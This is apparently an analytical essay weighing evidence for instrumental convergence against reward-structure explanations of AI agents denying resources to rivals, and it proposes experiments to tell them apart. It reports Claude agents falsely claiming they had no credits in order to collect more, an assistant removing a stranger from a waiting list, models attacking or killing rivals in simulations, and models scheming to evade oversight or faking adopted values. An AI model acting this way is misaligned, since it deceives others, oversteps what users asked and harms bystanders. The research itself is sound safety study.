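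The Claude agents' false claims are better evidence of acquisition. An agent would tell others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, and ask each of them for one, while the town's records showed that it still had credits to spend. Nobody had trained the agents to do this in the game, and the rules prohibited it. Default convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, because having more credits helps with almost anything an agent might do in the town. It also resembles a familiar human trick that the models could have learned from text.

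Agents' behaviour also depended on which other agents shared their town. Grok agents committed offences in 4.6 per cent of their actions in the all-Grok town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Companions also shaped the aggressive agents in Melting Pot, but through training, whereas the Grok agents changed without further training. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town and say that repeated runs were broadly similar. They used each company's cheaper models, so the table is a poor guide to how the companies' best models would behave.

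### Language models that write the players' code

*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, from March 2026, is the closest link to the earlier games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs that play Gathering and Cleanup, with all ten players running the same program. Each model receives feedback on how well its program did, revises it, and repeats this three times. The program changes in response to reward while the model stays fixed.

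The experiment compares two kinds of feedback. In one, the model receives only the average reward per player. In the other, it also receives measures of the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, though it is still instructed to maximize reward per player.

One example program for Gathering, produced with reward as the only feedback, gives each player a strip of the map but also includes elaborate combat rules. A player fires whenever it can finish off a rival, chases wounded rivals nearby, and flees when one more hit would remove it. The example program produced with fuller feedback assigns each part of the map to the nearest player, and no player ever fires.

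Attacking did not help with the goal the models were given. Every player ran the same program and the score was their average, so each hit removed a player whose apples would have counted. The peaceful programs were also already close to the maximum. About 120 apples that take 25 steps to regrow can supply at most 4.8 apples per step, and Gemini's programs averaged 4.59 with the fuller feedback and 4.58 without it.

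The combat plan is therefore a rare example of denial that doesn't serve the stated goal, which the reward-structure explanation doesn't easily account for. The plan most likely came from the prompt and what the model had already learned about such games. The instructions explained how to remove rivals and supplied functions for aiming the beam, although they also included a sample program that never fired it. The fuller feedback described a high peace score as less aggression, which was a hint against attacking. The printed programs are only examples, and the main results don't include how often players fired.

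In Cleanup, fuller feedback about the group raised efficiency from 1.14 to 1.37 for Claude and from 1.79 to 2.75 for Gemini, with no change to the reward. The example programs differ mainly in how they assign players to clean the river. The program written with reward feedback alone let only four of the ten players ever clean, while the one written with fuller feedback sent more players as pollution rose.

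### A stranger removed from a waiting list

A case of denial outside a simulation came to light in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class, and the assistant removed a stranger from the list. A place in a full class is a rival resource, so the request put him in competition with everyone ahead of him, but he had not asked the assistant to remove anyone. Ordinary requests often involve this kind of competition. The news report describes a single case and doesn't count similar requests that ended harmlessly, so it shows that an assistant can do this but not how often it happens.

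## How far the cases support default convergence

The experiments are good evidence that agents deny resources to rivals when denial raises their own reward. They are much weaker evidence that agents would do so for most possible goals, because nearly every experiment used one goal in one world, and people had chosen both.

### The case for default convergence

The best argument for default convergence is that denial emerged in a range of games. DeepMind's agents shot rivals with a beam when competing for apples, OpenAI's hiders locked away ramps, and an agent in Garbus and Pollack's food-trading world stood where others needed to put their food. The reward functions had no term for any of these behaviors, and the agents learned under different algorithms. Denial is therefore unlikely to depend on a rare coincidence of rules, since it turned up so often in games that different people wrote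 for different purposes.

Ability also seems to matter. In Gathering, players with larger networks and more foresight fought more. The twelve players in the 2017 orchard created their own shortage by getting better at picking apples. A defender of default convergence can therefore argue that denial should become more common as agents improve.

The designers' surprise adds less support for default convergence than it seems to. The box surfing and the locked boxes surprised Baker and colleagues, but the ramp defence did not. Leibo and colleagues used Gathering to test whether scarce apples would lead to conflict, so the shooting confirmed a hypothesis.

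### The case for the reward structure

A sceptic can argue that the designers built the conditions for denial into the games. Gathering and the orchard had food that only one player could eat, rivals who wanted it, and a beam that removed a rival without penalty. Hide-and-seek let agents lock objects and set the hiders against an opponent whose gains were their losses. Under these conditions, an agent that learns to increase its reward has a good chance of discovering denial, even if agents with other goals would not.

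The behaviour also followed the incentive fairly closely. Players didn't learn to attack when apples were very plentiful, and they stopped shooting in later games where a hit fined the victim instead of removing it. Ramp defence became a distinct stage only after the seekers learned to climb. Under other rules, similar learners waited for a hunting partner or traded fruit. Even the effect of network size reversed in Wolfpack, where larger networks made the wolves more cooperative.

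This explanation also assumes less. The rules of a game and the fact that training strengthens whatever raises reward explain most of what the agents did in it. Explaining any single game doesn't require the further claim that most goals would lead to the same behaviour, so support for that claim has to come from elsewhere.

But the strict version of the reward-structure explanation fails. Agents with the same rewards and rules behaved differently under different learning algorithms and batch sizes, and agents trained with aggressive agents stayed aggressive towards agents they had not trained with. A sceptic can count the algorithm and the other agents as part of the structure, but each addition makes the explanation harder to refute.

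### Whether the two explanations conflict

A defender can reply that the sceptic has described default convergence. Bostrom's thesis is about what would help an agent across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". On this reading, it was always a claim about what helps in most environments, and agents that fight over scarce apples but ignore each other when apples are plentiful behave as the thesis predicts.

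The reply is right about the individual games, but it also depends on the share of goals and environments in which denial benefits an agent, which the games don't measure. The sceptic's argument depends on the same share, because attributing denial to the peculiar rules of one environment assumes that such rules are unusual. Repeating Gathering a thousand times would not help either side, because it wouldn't show how often agents outside the laboratory have something like the game's beam and a reason to use it.

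The reply also makes default convergence too easy to defend, because a defender can count denial as confirmation and explain its absence by saying that denial wasn't advantageous in that environment. To make the claim testable, a defender has to say beforehand which environments count and how often denial should appear in them. This is hard to do from first principles. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow assigns probabilities to the possible desires of an imaginary superintelligent agent, but knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions the agent might face.

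### What a representative environment would contain

A training environment is a good guide to the world in which AI systems act only if the two are alike in the features that determine whether an agent gains by denying resources to others. One such feature is how often agents want the same scarce thing. Money, computing time and places in a fitness class are rival, meaning that one agent's use leaves less for others. Information usually isn't, because a file can be copied without removing the original. An environment with only rival resources, such as apples, therefore exaggerates the competition, while using only files would hide it.

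The alternatives to denial available to agents also matter. A player in Gathering can move, turn, shoot or stand still, but it can't buy an apple, ask for one or agree to take turns. The farmers in Fruit Market could trade but couldn't rob each other. A more representative environment would allow both trade and robbery, so that agents had to compare them.

The consequences of denial also differ outside the apple games. The games restart after 1,000 steps, and a player's record of shooting others does not carry over. People and companies that take what others need can face lawsuits, retaliation and a loss of trust, all of which reduce the benefit. But their gains can also accumulate for years, and they can store a surplus or use it to acquire more. The apple games left out this long-term accumulation, which is central to Omohundro's argument.

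Some defenders of the argument from convergence have begun to make assumptions about an AI system's environment. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that the traditional arguments may fail if people know nothing about the system's goals. They suggest strengthening the arguments by assuming, for example, that AI systems exist in hostile conditions, where people constantly replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. In such conditions, a desire for power or self-preservation would be more likely to end in catastrophe.

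That is a reasonable argument, but it makes the two explanations more similar. If hostile treatment produces the danger, the outcome depends on conditions that people set, much as Gathering's designers set the regrowth rate. The argument also needs separate evidence, since no experiment described here varies how people treat an agent over a long period.

Researchers could estimate the missing quantity more directly by randomly sampling the tasks people already give AI agents. For each task, they would record whether somebody else holds something that would help, whether the agent could take it, and whether taking it would still help once the likely consequences are taken into account. The man on the waiting list for a fitness class would count as one such case. The sample would cover only present uses, and more capable systems might have options that current ones lack.

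### Why another apple game would change little

Bayes' rule shows how much a new result should change the odds of one explanation against another. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the result under the first explanation and divided by its probability under the second. All the probabilities below are illustrative, and the last column assumes that each explanation starts with a 50 per cent chance.

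| Result | Probability under default convergence | Probability under the reward-structure explanation | Ratio | New chance of default convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn denial in a new game with scarce apples and a beam | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| They don't learn it in that game | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Agents with most of 20 varied goals learn denial in a world not built around conflict | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 88% |
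| Agents with most of those goals don't learn it | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 25% |

Seeing agents fight over scarce apples raises the probability of default convergence by about one percentage point, because the fight was very likely under both explanations. A peaceful outcome would have been more informative, but it was unlikely under either. The experiment with varied goals is informative whatever its result.

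Many weak results can add up if they are independent. Eight independent successes like the one in the first row would raise the chance of default convergence from 50 to about 61 per cent. But the real cases aren't independent, because several come from the same researchers and reuse the same orchard and beam. People are also more likely to write about agents that fight than about agents that pick apples peacefully, so the number of famous examples is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

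An experiment with random goals can still provide little evidence for default convergence. In Harris and Suo's maze, rewards depended on both agents' positions, which made some conflict likely under either explanation. If conflict had a probability of 0.9 under default convergence and 0.8 under the alternative, observing it would raise the chance of default convergence from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent.

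### Which tests are missing

The table compares the main cases on the features that bear on the dispute.

| Case | Zero-sum? | Means of denial supplied? | Final goal varied? | Denial absent under abundance? | Persistence tested once denial stopped paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, 2017 | No | Yes, a beam | No | Yes, when apples were very plentiful | Not reported |
| Orchard, 2017 | No | Yes, a beam | No | Unclear; players also tagged with many apples left | Not reported |
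| Orchards with fines, 2018 and 2020 | No | Only a fine | Only concern for others | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hide-and-seek, 2019 | Yes, with equal teams | Yes, a lock | Slightly, in side experiments | Doesn't apply | No; the new tasks had no rivals |
| Territory, 2021 | No | Yes, a weapon | Only selfish or shared rewards | Not reported | Partly; aggressors met strangers, but shooting could still pay |
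| Random goals in a maze, 2022 | No | Only blocking | Yes | Doesn't apply | No; the agents didn't learn |
| Food trading, 2023 | No | No | No | Only one food became plentiful | Not reported |
| Two starving language models, 2025 | No formal rewards | Yes, killing | No goal given | Fewer attacks in a larger world with food | No training in the game |

The maze is the only case with a wide range of final goals, but a program computed the best policies there, so no agents were trained. Default convergence is about trained agents with widely varied goals, and none of these cases has both. The side experiments in hide-and-seek come closest, but they covered only food and exploration.

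The other large gap is in evidence on whether the behavior persists when scarcity eases. Leibo and colleagues report how often players fired at different levels of scarcity, but they measured each group at the level where it had trained. They don't report how players trained with scarce apples behave when apples are plentiful.

The food-trading world is the only case where trained agents interfered with others even though the designers had not built in a way to do so. It deserves more attention than it has received in this debate, although the obstruction appeared in a minority of runs and may have been accidental.

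### From useful to pursued

Even if someone showed that denial would help with most goals, Thorstad's objection would still apply, because agents may not pursue what is useful to them, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity.

Gallow makes a similar point. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. To predict whether an agent will seek something, we need to know how much time and other resources the attempt would take, how likely it is to succeed and what the agent could do instead.

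The starving language models show that agents don't always pursue what would help them. Taking a neighbour's energy would have kept any of the eight models alive for longer, yet GPT-4o usually attacked and five of the others never did. Apart from what chance can explain in so few trials, the difference must come largely from the models themselves. In the apple games, agents nearly always pursue what would help them, because they are rewarded only for apples and lose nothing but time by attacking.

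Defenders sometimes answer Gallow by arguing that acquiring things will have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this argument already makes a claim about the agent's desires. The objection seems right about scruples but less convincing about time and skill. In the earlier illustration of Gathering, a player that needs 10 steps to remove its rival for 25 steps gains by attacking only if fewer than about 0.29 apples arrive per step. If it needs just 1 step, the limit rises to about 0.38. A more skilful player would therefore attack in more environments, even though its desires are the same.

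These cases are weaker evidence of how far agents would go. The farmers in Fruit Market finished with only a few pieces of fruit, whereas Qwen 2.5 72B took far more power from the hospital grid than it could use. But the size of each game limited the worst an agent could do.

Thorstad also doubts that systems with a good grasp of morality would make such extreme mistakes. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of how a model would act, and GPT-4o also killed its starving neighbour more often than any other model did. Cappelen and colleagues point to tests in which leading models schemed to avoid oversight or pretended to have adopted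 new values. Those tests show that models can misbehave despite knowing better, but not that they would go as far as disempowering humanity.

The amount of evidence someone needs depends on what they are trying to prove. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, criticises Cappelen and colleagues for failing to substantiate the claim that extremely powerful AI systems will enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that convergence is only one of several reasons they give for lowering their estimate of the chance that alignment succeeds, so it needs to lower that estimate by only a few percentage points. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Both are sound arguments for caution, but neither is evidence for default convergence.

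Cappelen and colleagues also argue that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which requires rivals of roughly comparable power. The orchard offers limited support for this. The clearest territory on the open map arose when only one player had a beam, and it belonged to that player. But equally armed players also shot each other, both on that map and in Gathering, so comparable power did not prevent fighting.

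### What agents with random goals would choose

Gallow tests the convergence thesis by imagining an agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome, and how much Sia wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants any other. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected value. In a single decision between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, so an agent like this would be as likely to prefer tagging a rival as leaving it alone.

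Random desires still create some biases. Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and allow more choices later. Suppose it can take a prize today or wait and choose one of four others, and it can see what all five are. It will take today's prize only if that is the best of the five, so it waits with a probability of 80 per cent.

Gallow finds no such general bias towards resources, technology or survival. Sia might even choose Russian roulette over a safe option if surviving each round gave it another choice and the safe option ended the game. Gallow told readers of a draft that the large number of power-seeking plans makes Sia more likely to choose one, but that their lower predictability makes this less likely, and that it is difficult to say which effect is stronger.

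The preference for leaving less to chance also applies to the maze. The agent representing a human, H, did worse when the other agent, A, had more places to go, because H couldn't tell which one A would choose. An H with random desires might therefore gain by confining A. But A couldn't make H more predictable by trapping it, because A already knew H's fixed policy. The wish to make another agent more predictable could motivate denial even where neither agent wants anything the other has, although the attempt might have unpredictable results.

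Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion by comparing the outcomes an agent can bring about from different positions. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power can put an agent in such a position. If they improve the agent's prospects whatever it wants, almost any agent will prefer to have them and may take some risk to get them.

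The two results differ partly because of what the agents can care about. Gallow lets Sia care about how it reaches an outcome, so an apple eaten in peace and an apple eaten after shooting a rival can have unrelated values. In Tarsney's model, different choices can lead to the same outcome, and the agent cares only about that outcome. Tarsney's model fits the apple games better, because a player's reward depends on how many apples it gets, not on how it gets them. Which model fits an advanced AI system is an empirical question about its goals.

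Even in Tarsney's model, an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, because most choices mean giving something up. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth.

| Agent | Value of being able to rule one out | Value of being able to favour one |
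|---|---|---|
| Content with every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the position that rules out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the position that favours the one good outcome. Neither position gives more power in a sense that would predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions avoids this problem without further assumptions about where the goals come from.

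Attacking a rival in Gathering involves this kind of trade-off, because a player that spends ten steps aiming can't spend them collecting apples. Locking a ramp is much closer to a pure gain in power. It keeps the seekers from using the ramp to get in, and the hiders lose almost nothing except the time it takes, since they can always unlock it again. Tarsney's result applies best when agents give up little to deny a rival something, and here the hiders give up unusually little. This may be why hide-and-seek looks like such a good example of convergence.

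Tarsney argues that convergence is also a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would be attractive for almost any goal. It is a much weaker guide to agents in a world of many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and rules out some good options. The lone tagger, the hiders in their preparation phase and the agent facing an opponent that never adapts all had large advantages. Someone who expects one AI system to become far more powerful than everyone else can therefore take these cases more seriously than someone who expects many systems to hold each other in check.

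The argument for denial needs a further step, because gaining power doesn't always take power from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza, and sharing that power doesn't reduce it. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power comes at least partly at the expense of others'. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal, so these results support acquisition better than denial.

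Thorstad's objection to random goals is more basic. Most ways of shuffling the values of an agent that wants to be shut down would make it want to stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad gives the example of someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of shuffled values that favour a crime, but hardly makes this person more likely to commit one.

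The result of counting states can also depend on how a modeller divides the environment into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorem of Turner and colleagues now implies that entering it is optimal for most rearrangements of the rewards. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, their number is a poor guide to what it would do.

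A defender can answer that the count still matters when developers have little control over the goals that training produces. Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals, but expects the range of mistakes to narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. The games can't settle this disagreement about how training works, because their designers chose the rewards and rarely checked what the agents would pursue in other environments.

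### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would train agents with many final goals in one environment containing food, tools and a neighbouring agent with its own goal. People who haven't seen the map could write 40 goals in advance, such as reaching a hill, arranging stones in a pattern or keeping a lamp lit. Researchers would train several agents on each goal under more than one algorithm, then count how often the agents removed, blocked or locked out the neighbour.

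For each goal, the researchers should also measure whether denial increases an agent's reward. They could train some agents with denial disabled and compare their rewards with those of the others, keeping the neighbour's policy the same for both groups. The share of goals for which denial increases reward would test the claim that it is useful for most goals. The share of those goals for which agents learn denial would show how often they pursue it when it is useful. If denial increases reward for 30 of the 40 goals but agents learn it for only 5, defenders are right that denial is usually useful but wrong that agents usually learn it, at least for that kind of learner.

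Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. OpenAI's exploring agents had a goal unrelated to hiding, McKee and colleagues varied how much agents cared about others, and Harris and Suo drew goals at random. Combining trained agents with a broad set of goals would be more informative than extending any one of these studies.

A second experiment would penalize a player for each successful act of denial and raise the penalty until it stopped attacking. In the Gathering illustration with 0.1 apples per step and a 25-step removal, an attack gains 0.75 apples, so a player that cares only about apples should stop once the penalty exceeds that amount. A player that keeps attacking at a penalty of 2 apples has either learned badly or come to value the attack for its own sake. Repeating this across many goals would show how much agents will typically give up for control, which is a small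 version of Thorstad's question about degree.

To test persistence, researchers could train players under scarcity, freeze their policies and move them to an orchard where apples never run short. A comparison group would train in the rich orchard from the start. If the transferred players fired much more often than the comparison group, they would have learned a habit that continued after the scarcity behind it had ended. Letting them resume training would show how quickly the habit faded. Thorstad mentions a related failure, in which an agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful and then caused deforestation elsewhere.

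A lasting habit would be a safety problem, though it wouldn't confirm default convergence. It would count against the simplest form of the reward-structure explanation, since the agents' current rewards would no longer account for what they did.

Finally, researchers could use environments that nobody designed around conflict. One team might collect existing worlds built to teach navigation, construction or office work, and another might add a second agent with an unrelated task. The agents could move objects and get in each other's way, and they could also ask, wait or trade, but they would have no beam. Melting Pot's games are varied, but they would probably contain too many conflicts because their designers chose them to test social behaviour. A better sample would include many worlds in which the two agents have no reason to notice each other, because the two sides disagree partly about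 how common such worlds are.
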